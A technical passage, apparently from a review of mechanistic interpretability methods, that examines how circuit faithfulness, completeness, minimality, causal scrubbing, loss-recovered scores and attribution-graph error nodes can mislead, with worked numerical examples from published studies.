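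These two cases are enough to expose C₁ in the toy model, because removing it leaves C₂ running and the circuit-removed score is 1, the worst result. They can miss a backup that shares an earlier stage with the part it replaces. Suppose a stage S works out which name is repeated, and either of two heads, A and B, can use that information to copy the other name. The logit difference is 4 if S and at least one of the heads work, and 0 otherwise. Take the circuit {S, A}:

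- Alone, it has a logit difference of 4, so it is perfectly faithful.
- Removing it leaves B with no information from S. The logit difference is 0, so the circuit-removed score is perfect too.
- With K = {A}, the circuit is left with S and scores 0, while the model is left with S and B and scores 4. The incompleteness score is 4.

The naive IOI circuit would probably do well on the circuit-removed score even though it lacks all eight backup heads, because it includes the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and at least some of the backup heads depend on them. Removing one class of heads at a time is a better test for this kind of omission, and it needs only one additional comparison per class.

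The circuit-removed score is still much better than faithfulness alone, as Chang and Bergen's experiments show. They looked for subsets of a model's parameters that predict each token from the one just before it, with all other parameters set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a subset with 0.17 percent of the non-embedding parameters produced surprisals (negative log probabilities of the actual tokens) that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a simple table of word-pair frequencies. When Chang and Bergen dropped the penalty on subset size, the correlation rose to 0.987. But the same search on an untrained, randomly initialized Pythia 1B reached 0.896. A flexible enough search can therefore build a sufficient circuit from parts that never performed the task. Part of the evidence that the subsets matter in the trained models is that removing them badly damaged the models' predictions.

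Chang and Bergen do not claim that their parameter subsets are complete, and they say that other parameters might make the same predictions. One working subset is enough for their purpose, which is to give researchers a simple base to which they can add other circuits. Someone who wants to delete a behavior from a model needs a more complete explanation, because a backup outside the circuit could restore the behavior.

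### What noising and denoising miss

The direction of the intervention partly determines which parts a researcher overlooks. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores one activation to its normal value. In both cases, researchers keep the connections that change the output.

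*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyzes the two directions by sorting a component's inputs into three kinds of gates. An AND gate responds only if all its inputs are active, and an OR gate responds if any input is active. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. The researchers built each gate in a tiny transformer with two heads, A₁ and A₂. The outputs below follow from their settings.

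| Gate | Neither head active | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Both | Change from removing A₁ (noising) | Change from restoring A₁ (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Noising A₁ alone does not change the OR gate's output because A₂ is still active, and denoising A₁ alone does not restore the AND gate's output because A₂ is still missing.

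Most algorithms for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to lose parts of OR gates. When two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed an OR gate, ACDC keeps only one because it tests connections one after another. If it ablates A₁ first, the output stays the same, so it removes A₁. Ablating A₂ then makes the output collapse, so it keeps A₂. In the opposite order, it would keep A₁. Algorithms that train a mask over all connections also keep one head, because a second would enlarge the circuit without improving the match. Which head they keep depends on the mask's starting values. Algorithms that estimate each connection's effect from a gradient, with everything else active, find neither head.

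The same reasoning gives the smallest circuit that can pass each test. A perfectly faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate. A circuit whose removal does the most damage needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate. Researchers who look for a small circuit with high faithfulness will therefore drop the backups, while those who look for one with a good circuit-removed score will drop parts the mechanism needs.

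This derivation assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, and the researchers acknowledge that gates in between make the effects hard to isolate. In the example with S, A and B, removing S alone destroys the behavior, so the smallest circuit that passes the removal test leaves out both interchangeable heads, A and B.

The proposed remedy is to search with both noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising are classified as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The researchers tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, comparing circuits with equal numbers of connections. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing those found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. On the IOI task, for circuits of 5,000 connections found with trained masks, two noising circuits differed on average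 in about 510 more connections than two combined circuits did. This would be expected if noising picks arbitrarily among interchangeable parts.

Faithfulness hardly changed, except with the gradient-based algorithm, where noising alone did clearly worse. The researchers concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. But the faithfulness test ignores backups, so it could not have shown an improvement that comes from finding them.

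The gate labels are less certain than the overall result. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections are mislabeled AND. The researchers assume that circuits of equal size largely avoid this. The mix of gates also depends on the algorithm. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while the trained masks found mostly ADDER connections. Still, the OR gates in the IOI circuit mostly received input from heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads, and the AND gates from heads with different functions, which fits the idea that OR gates join backups.

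Denoising may still miss backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Both heads in the tiny transformer are always active, whereas the backup heads mostly start copying the name once the Name Mover Heads are knocked out. Denoising restores activations from a normal run, in which the backup heads did little, so restoring them might change little. Finding these heads requires knocking out the main heads and letting the rest of the model respond, as Wang and colleagues did.

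### Minimality

The full model is perfectly faithful and perfectly complete, so neither test by itself stops a researcher from including everything. Minimality requires that each part of the circuit makes a difference. For a part v, Wang and colleagues look for a set K of other parts for which

minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. They need K because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one part of C₁ changes nothing, and a simple test would call every part in the circuit useless. With K = C₂, only C₁ is left to do the task, so removing any part of it lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

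For most of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's own class as K, and they chose K more carefully for the others. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the full model's, but the effects varied widely. Once two of the three heads that detect duplicates were gone, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, or by 37 percent of the full model's. At the other extreme, removing either of two backup heads lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after all the main Name Mover Heads and the suppressing heads were gone.

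Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because a circuit is complete only if every K gives a small score, while a head passes the minimality test if at least one K gives a large score. Each head in the IOI circuit has about 34 million possible sets K, and a researcher can pick a favorable one, so a 1 percent change under the best K found is weak evidence that the head matters. Formal statistical tests of minimality try to provide stronger evidence.

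Minimality also works against completeness when researchers test parts one at a time with everything else intact. Backup parts then look unnecessary, and removing them leaves a smaller circuit that is just as faithful. Someone who plans to switch off a behavior would want those backups in the circuit.

### Size and faithfulness

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so researchers have to decide how much larger a circuit they will accept for a higher score. But the naive IOI circuit came closer to the full model than the one with twice as many heads, partly because errors within a circuit can cancel. These effects can be large. Removing the two suppressing heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, above the full model's. A curve of faithfulness scores across circuit sizes is therefore a better measure of a method than a single score at one size.

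Arora and colleagues plotted such curves for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the top k, and varied k. For each of four sentence types, they chose the parts using 300 sentence pairs and tested the circuit on 40 others. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output values. The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier had a faithfulness near 1 and a circuit-removed score near 0.

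This is a strong result on both of the usual tests, and the circuit is small enough that a person could at least list its neurons. But the result doesn't show that the 200 neurons include every backup. If some of the 200 detect early on whether the subject is singular, removing those alone would bring the circuit-removed score close to 0, even if the circuit were missing backups.

The circuit also looks much larger once the claim covers the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, removed the weakest connections between them, and found that they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to get just over 80 percent faithfulness. A circuit with relatively few neurons can therefore still have far too many connections to follow.

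Arora and colleagues traced how a chat model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning the groups up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. This supports the roles they assigned to those groups, but the account covers less than a tenth of the neurons the search found. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

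### Fixing the performance and comparing sizes

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reverse the usual procedure by fixing how well a circuit must perform and then asking how small it can be. They also train their own small transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

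"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measures circuit size on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a trained mask selects the circuit, which is the smallest set of parts that keeps the loss at 0.15 when all other parts are fixed at their average over the training data. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct answer. Circuit size is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged across tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data, and the ratio was similar at other target losses.

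A fixed target loss makes models easier to compare because it avoids dividing by a different gap for each one. But like accuracy, it measures success at the task, not resemblance to the model. If the full model has a loss of 0.05, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 reaches the target although it behaves noticeably worse. Searching for the smallest circuit also favors dropping backups, as the OR gate illustrates. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the circuits from the model, which severely impaired its performance.

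The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections, which is small enough to check by hand. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records their type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model failed in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. An incomplete circuit could also lead to a correct prediction, but the result still provides evidence that scores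 on the original prompts could not.

The search didn't guarantee minimality even here. It left in some parts that had a negligible effect on the loss, and the researchers removed these parts by hand. They studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day.

Gao and colleagues also report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, and they don't expect sparse models to match the leading models. They haven't been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, single parts still mix several concepts. The researchers treat circuit size as only a proxy for whether a person can understand the circuit, and they think full confidence in a circuit's faithfulness would require some form of causal scrubbing,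 a stricter test than mean ablation.

To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to the part that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and both come from a dense model with only four layers.

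## Fraction of loss recovered

Mean ablation tests which parts of a model matter for a behavior, and causal scrubbing also tests what those parts compute. In early experiments with their sparse models, Gao and colleagues found even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They reported their results as the fraction of loss recovered, and researchers who train sparse dictionaries use a statistic with the same name. Both statistics are easy to misread because a high percentage can accompany a large loss.

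### The hypothesis as a graph

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a smaller graph of the steps the model supposedly carries out, and a map that assigns each step to a part of the model. Any part with no assigned step is unimportant under the hypothesis.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. They hypothesize that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of those results is true. Part C also feeds into D but is unimportant under this hypothesis.

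If this hypothesis is correct, two kinds of swaps should be harmless. While the model processes (5, 6, 7), researchers can give A its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can also take C's activation, and the second and third numbers where they enter A, from any input, because these are unimportant under the hypothesis.

### Recursive resampling

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It starts at the output and works backward. For the toy model, one run could go like this:

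1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label.
2. D's check is true for this input, so pick another input for which it is true, say (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A's check is true and B's is false. For A, pick a new input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 9). For B, pick one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 5).
4. Take C's activation from a random input, and replace the numbers that A and B should ignore with random ones.
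5. Compute A and B from these numbers, then D from A, B and C, and measure the loss against the label from step 1.

D now receives activations from several unrelated inputs, but its output should still mean "true". Researchers repeat the procedure for many reference inputs and average the loss. If the average is well above the model's normal loss, at least one swap removed information the model uses, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

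The result, unlike a faithfulness score, depends on the role the hypothesis gives each part, because these roles determine which swaps are allowed. If A really checked whether the first number is greater than 6, replacing 5 with 8 would change its output, and the loss would probably rise.

Chan and colleagues replace activations with ones from other inputs (resampling) because calling a part unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model would work the same if the part were always zero. In their example, a model trained with dropout normally relies on a part M2 but switches to a backup, M3, when dropout sets M2 to zero. Setting M2 to zero or to its average (also assumed to be zero) activates the backup, so M2 looks unimportant. With an activation from another input, the model keeps using M2 but gets the wrong information from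 it, so performance falls. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

### The shuffled-label baseline

To turn the scrubbed loss into a percentage, Chan and colleagues compare it with the loss they get by shuffling the labels, so that each of the model's outputs is scored against the label of a random input:

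fraction of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

They chose this baseline because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. Someone who knows nothing about how the model works could propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Scrubbing under that hypothesis lets any output replace any other, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels, so it recovers 0 percent.

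Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". They use it to help compare losses, and claim only that hypotheses closer to 100 percent make predictions more consistent with the model. They point out that the shuffled loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess made without any information, a difference that mattered a great deal in their experiments.

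### Testing an explanation of a parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". On random strings, its accuracy is 99.99 percent and its loss is 0.0003.

A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test requires that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left. The researchers believed, from earlier work on the model, that two heads output the result of the count test and a third outputs the result of the horizon test. Scrubbing under this hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the loss.

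The hypothesis was slightly wrong, because the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93 percent. The researchers note that they could not have told from the 88 percent alone that anything was missing. The count test and the corrected test agree on most strings, so most of the swaps that the wrong hypothesis allowed were harmless.

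They then made the explanation more detailed. An attention head in the first layer computes, for each position, the proportion of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. The new hypothesis says that the counting heads use this proportion at the start of the string, while the horizon head checks every position for a violation. Specifying how the counting heads get their information lowered the score from 93 to 88 percent.

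Specifying the horizon head's input position by position reduced the score to 77 percent. The horizon head responds to a violation at any single position, and scrubbing now drew the input for each position from a different string. With up to 40 separate draws, at least one usually contained a sign of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't account for. The scrubbed model therefore classified too many strings as unbalanced, and its loss on balanced strings was 3.61. A more accurate description of the proportion, which allowed for some attention to earlier positions, raised the score to 84 percent.

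Combining both detailed accounts recovered 72 percent of the loss. The combined loss of 1.22 is about the sum of the losses for the two separate accounts, 0.53 and 0.68, so small inaccuracies add up as an explanation covers more of the model. This is a problem for any fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 85 percent, the vague claim about three heads would pass despite including a known mistake, while the combined account would fail even though it explains much more of how the model works.

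A more specific hypothesis can also score higher for a bad reason. When the researchers split the horizon head's input at each position into several terms and drew each term from a different string, the score rose from 77 to 84 percent because mixing the terms diluted the stray signs of imbalance. The researchers don't consider this a real improvement, because the hypothesis also allows all the terms to come from the same string, which gives a score of 77 percent. They suggest letting an adversary choose which terms to draw together, so that a hypothesis can't benefit from a lucky choice.

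### Worse than a constant guess

After publishing these results, the researchers acknowledged that the hypothesis with 72 percent had a higher loss than a model that ignores its input. Of the random strings, 26 percent are balanced. A model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

−(0.26 · ln 0.26 + 0.74 · ln 0.74) = 0.573,

which is less than half of 1.22. The table compares the main hypotheses with this constant guess. The percentages relative to the constant guess, and the constant guess's own accuracy and percentage, follow from the published losses and the share of balanced strings.

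| What determines the output | Loss | Recovered, relative to shuffled labels | Recovered, relative to a constant guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads, with the plain count test | 0.52 | 88% | 9% | 88% |
| Three heads, with the corrected count test | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| Detailed account of the counting heads | 0.53 | 88% | 8% | 87% |
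| Detailed account of the horizon head | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% | 74% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | −651% | 61% |

A constant guess scores 87 percent on the researchers' scale, almost as much as their first hypothesis. Scores are this high because the model is extremely confident. With shuffled labels, it is wrong 39 percent of the time and its loss is 4.30, so each mistake adds about 11 nats on average. This corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of roughly one in 60,000. Any hypothesis that avoids most of these mistakes recovers most of the loss.

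The researchers still consider the 72 percent result meaningful. Scrubbing replaces activations with other real activations, so the scrubbed model stays about as confident as the original even when it has lost some of the information that justified that confidence. The researchers expect that rescaling and shifting the scrubbed model's outputs to fit the data would give a much lower loss than the constant guess.

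The accuracies support this defense, since the scrubbed model is right on 82 percent of the strings and the constant guess on only 74 percent. A model that was right as often as the scrubbed model but always gave its answer a probability of 99.9 percent would have a loss of about 1.24, close to the 1.22 in the experiment. If it gave the same answers with a probability of 82 percent, its loss would be 0.47, lower than the constant guess's.

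The detailed hypothesis captures some of how the model distinguishes balanced strings from unbalanced ones. But the 72 percent score overstates how much of the model's performance it explains, and the large negative score relative to the constant guess understates it just as misleadingly. Reporting the raw losses next to both baselines would let readers see this.

Differences between hypotheses also look small on this scale. To check whether the first-layer head mattered to the counting heads, the researchers replaced its output with one from a random string. This version recovered 84 percent of the loss, compared with 88 percent when the head kept its role. The difference of four percentage points corresponds to about 0.17 nats, or nearly a third of the constant guess's loss.

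### Errors that cancel out

The average loss can also return to normal when the scrubbed model behaves differently from the original on many inputs. Suppose a model has to add four numbers, the last of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and its answer is always 2 too high. Its average absolute error is 2. Now test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with one from a random input, with these results:

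- Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1. The answer drops by 2, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1. The answer rises by 2, and the error is 4.

The average is 0.5 · 2 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.25 · 4 = 2, the same as before. The false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss, although the scrubbed model gives a different answer half the time.

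Such cancellation is impossible if a model's loss is zero on every input, because scrubbing can't improve its performance anywhere to offset the damage. The parenthesis checker comes close to zero loss, but even a very good language model has considerable loss on many tokens of ordinary text, because many continuations are plausible. Full recovery is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a model that solves its task almost perfectly.

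As with faithfulness scores, researchers can fix this by comparing the two models on each input and averaging the absolute differences. In the example, the answer changes by 2 on half the inputs, so the average difference is 1 and the failure is visible. For a language model, researchers could measure the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions for each prompt.

This remedy requires the explanation to account for the model's random errors as well, which is why Chan and colleagues prefer the average loss. They point out that even a randomly initialized model, which does nothing interesting, produces specific outputs that would have to be explained if outputs were compared individually. In a trained model, a neuron that represents two unrelated things makes small errors when both occur together. Scrubbing can move these errors to other inputs without changing their average size, and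 an input-by-input comparison would count this against an explanation that correctly describes what the neuron is for.

Whether to compare average loss or individual outputs depends on the claim. An explanation of why a model does well on average doesn't have to reproduce the model's noise. An explanation used to predict what the model will do with a particular prompt has to match its outputs, and a perfect match in average loss gives little assurance of that. But even a perfect match on every input wouldn't prove the explanation right, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

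Causal scrubbing also doesn't test how the model carries out each step of the hypothesis. If a single step is "sort the list", the test accepts any part of the model that sorts lists, by any method. A hypothesis can fail for describing the wrong sorting method only if it lists that method's intermediate steps. Chan and colleagues allow researchers to rewrite the model's computation in any form that gives the same result on every input, and they call this one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

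### Loss recovered by a sparse dictionary

For sparse dictionaries, the fraction of loss recovered measures only how well the dictionary reproduces a model's activations. It doesn't test any hypothesis about what the features mean. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) gives the usual procedure, which runs a language model three times on the same text. The first run is normal, the second replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, and the third sets those activations to zero. The score is

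(L_zero − L_dictionary) / (L_zero − L_model).

A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0 percent.

Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0 and the loss rises to 3.3 with the dictionary in place. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 10, the dictionary recovers (10 − 3.3) / (10 − 3.0) = 96 percent. If the baseline instead replaces the activations with their mean, and this gives a loss of 5, the same dictionary recovers (5 − 3.3) / (5 − 3.0) = 85 percent. In both cases, the loss is 0.3 nats higher than the full model's, so the model gives the actual next token about 26 percent less probability on (geometric) average.

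A worse dictionary, with a loss of 4.0, would still recover 86 percent relative to zero ablation but only 50 percent relative to mean ablation, so the zero baseline can make a large rise in loss look small. The baseline also depends on where researchers insert the dictionary. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed, while setting the output of one MLP to zero removes only that MLP's contribution. The same rise in loss will therefore usually look smaller for a dictionary trained on the residual stream than for one trained on an MLP's output.

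The score also depends on the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on activations from medical questions and answers, and these consistently recovered more of the loss than general-purpose dictionaries for the same models. A general-purpose dictionary with a high average score can thus still poorly describe how a model handles a specialized subject.

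A dictionary can lack features for rare concepts with little effect on the average loss. O'Neill and colleagues recount an example from earlier work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs. A dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Few texts mention any given borough, so the missing features would barely change the average loss, but they would matter to someone trying to explain the model's answer to a question about London.

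### The loss gap as a training budget

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue that the zero baseline makes even very poor explanations look good. They propose measuring the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. Their 16-million-feature dictionary, trained on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation. But with the dictionary inserted, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

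The two numbers differ so much because the loss falls more slowly as training goes on. The first small fraction of the training compute takes a model from random guessing to fairly good predictions, and most of the rest produces only small improvements. A loss gap that is tiny compared with the increase from zero ablation can therefore be as large as the improvement from most of the training compute.

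To make the conversion, researchers need a curve showing how the loss of similar models falls as training compute increases. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.3 nats near the full model's compute budget, a dictionary that raises the loss by 0.3 nats corresponds to 10 percent of the compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 0.15 nats, the same dictionary corresponds to 1 percent. The result depends as much on the steepness of the curve as on the dictionary, so these percentages aren't directly comparable between model families either.

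The training budget is still the more informative of the two numbers, because it compares the loss gap with differences between real models and doesn't depend on an artificial baseline. The main obstacle is that calculating it requires a series of comparable models. OpenAI had a series that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but researchers who study another company's model often have nothing similar. The calculation also uses the average loss, so errors can still cancel out. And a model with a dictionary inserted may fail at different things than a smaller model with the same loss.

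No measure based on loss alone can show that a dictionary is a good explanation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could assign a separate feature to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, with 100 percent of the loss recovered and no training compute lost, but it would work like a lookup table and explain nothing.

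Recent dictionaries show a milder form of this conflict. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered together with an automated interpretability score, a measure of how well written descriptions of the features fit their activity. These are five of its dictionaries, all trained with the same budget:

| Average number of active features | Loss recovered | Interpretability score |
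|---|---|---|
| 1,924 | 0.997 | 0.689 |
| 804 | 0.992 | 0.723 |
| 378 | 0.988 | 0.766 |
| 220 | 0.987 | 0.798 |
| 107 | 0.979 | 0.844 |

The dictionary that recovers the most loss has the least interpretable features, and it uses about 18 times as many of them at once as the sparsest dictionary. A threshold on loss recovered would therefore favor the dictionaries that are hardest to understand.

All five scores are high, but the unrecovered share is 2.1 percent for the sparsest dictionary and 0.3 percent for the densest, a sevenfold difference. GPT-4's dictionary, at 0.982, would fall within the range of this table. The conversion from loss to compute differs between models, so these dictionaries don't necessarily lose the equivalent of 90 percent of the training compute as GPT-4's does, but a score of 0.98 doesn't rule out a reduction that large. Whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct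 also appears as unexplained error in the attribution graphs that researchers build from its features.

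## Error nodes in attribution graphs

The fraction of loss recovered is an average over a large body of text, so it doesn't show where a dictionary fails on a particular prompt. An attribution graph does, because it traces how a model arrives at its output for one prompt and puts whatever the dictionary missed into separate error nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They also proposed two scores for how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors.

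### Building the graph

The features in these graphs come from transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Per-layer transcoders are simpler because their features contribute only to the layer where they read.

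Putting transcoders in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its errors accumulate, because a wrong prediction at one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoders' training data contained only inputs from the original model. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model in two ways:

- At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. Each of these differences becomes an error node.
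- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. They do the same with the scaling factors in the model's normalization steps.

The adjusted model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder. If a transcoder always predicted zero, the error nodes would contain the complete MLP outputs, and the two models' outputs would still match. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

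With attention and normalization fixed, every connection between two features is linear, so each edge in the graph has a definite value. If feature s has activation a and its connection to feature t has weight w on this prompt, the edge from s to t has value a · w. The edges into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if this input is high enough. Besides features and error nodes, the graph contains the prompt's tokens and the logits of likely outputs. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path to the output starts at one or the other.

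A much harder test leaves out the error nodes and recomputes attention instead of freezing it. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, a 10-million-feature version. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This excludes trivial continuations, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5 percent per layer, so fairly small errors at each layer are enough to change the most likely token on half of these prompts.

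### The influence matrix

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by calculating how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming weights by their total so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes from s.

Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other node is therefore

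B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The shorter form holds because multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + A² + …) cancels every term except I.

Consider a small graph with one token, two features and one output logit:

- The logit takes 0.6 of its input from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from an error node.
- F1 takes 0.5 from the token and 0.5 from an error node.
- F2 takes 0.9 from the token and 0.1 from an error node.

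The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that starts at tokens and passes only through features:

0.6 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.57.

The other 0.43 starts at error nodes. Of this, 0.10 reaches the logit directly, 0.30 goes through F1 and 0.03 through F2.

The graph completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that comes from tokens and features, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the logit. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out two details of the definition. The logit itself counts with a weight of 1, and tokens and error nodes drop out of the average because they have no inputs. For the small graph, this gives

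(1 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.9) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 1.47 / 1.9 = 0.77.

The same graph therefore scores 0.57 or 0.77, depending on whether an error early in a path counts against the whole path or only the node it enters. This sense of "completeness" also differs from those introduced earlier because calculating it involves no ablation.

Neither score subtracts a baseline. Tokens also influence the output directly, through the residual stream and the attention heads, so a transcoder with no active features would still score above zero.

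### Short paths

One of the example prompts is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

Most of the difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. In a single chain with n edges, where every node gets a share c of its input from the previous node and the rest from an error node, the completeness score is c and the replacement score is c^n. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Applying these lengths to the completeness scores for the telephone prompt gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, which are close to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because real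 graphs contain many paths of different lengths, but it suggests that per-layer transcoders explain each step almost as well as the cross-layer transcoder and score lower because their paths have more steps.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may not be more accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapses these into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also saw the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this. They acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it. In that case, the less accurate graph would have the higher replacement score.

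### More active features

The scores also depend on how many features contribute to a node's input, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative edges from canceling. Suppose a node receives +3 and −1 from two features and +1 from an error node. The error supplies a third of the net input of 3, but a fifth of the absolute total of 5. If another transcoder makes the same prediction with four features that contribute +5, +2, −3 and −2, the net input and the error stay the same, but the error's share of the absolute total drops to 1/13, or about 8 percent.

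Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. The error's share would then be 25 percent with two features and 12.5 percent with four, so the second transcoder would still look better even though its prediction is no more accurate.

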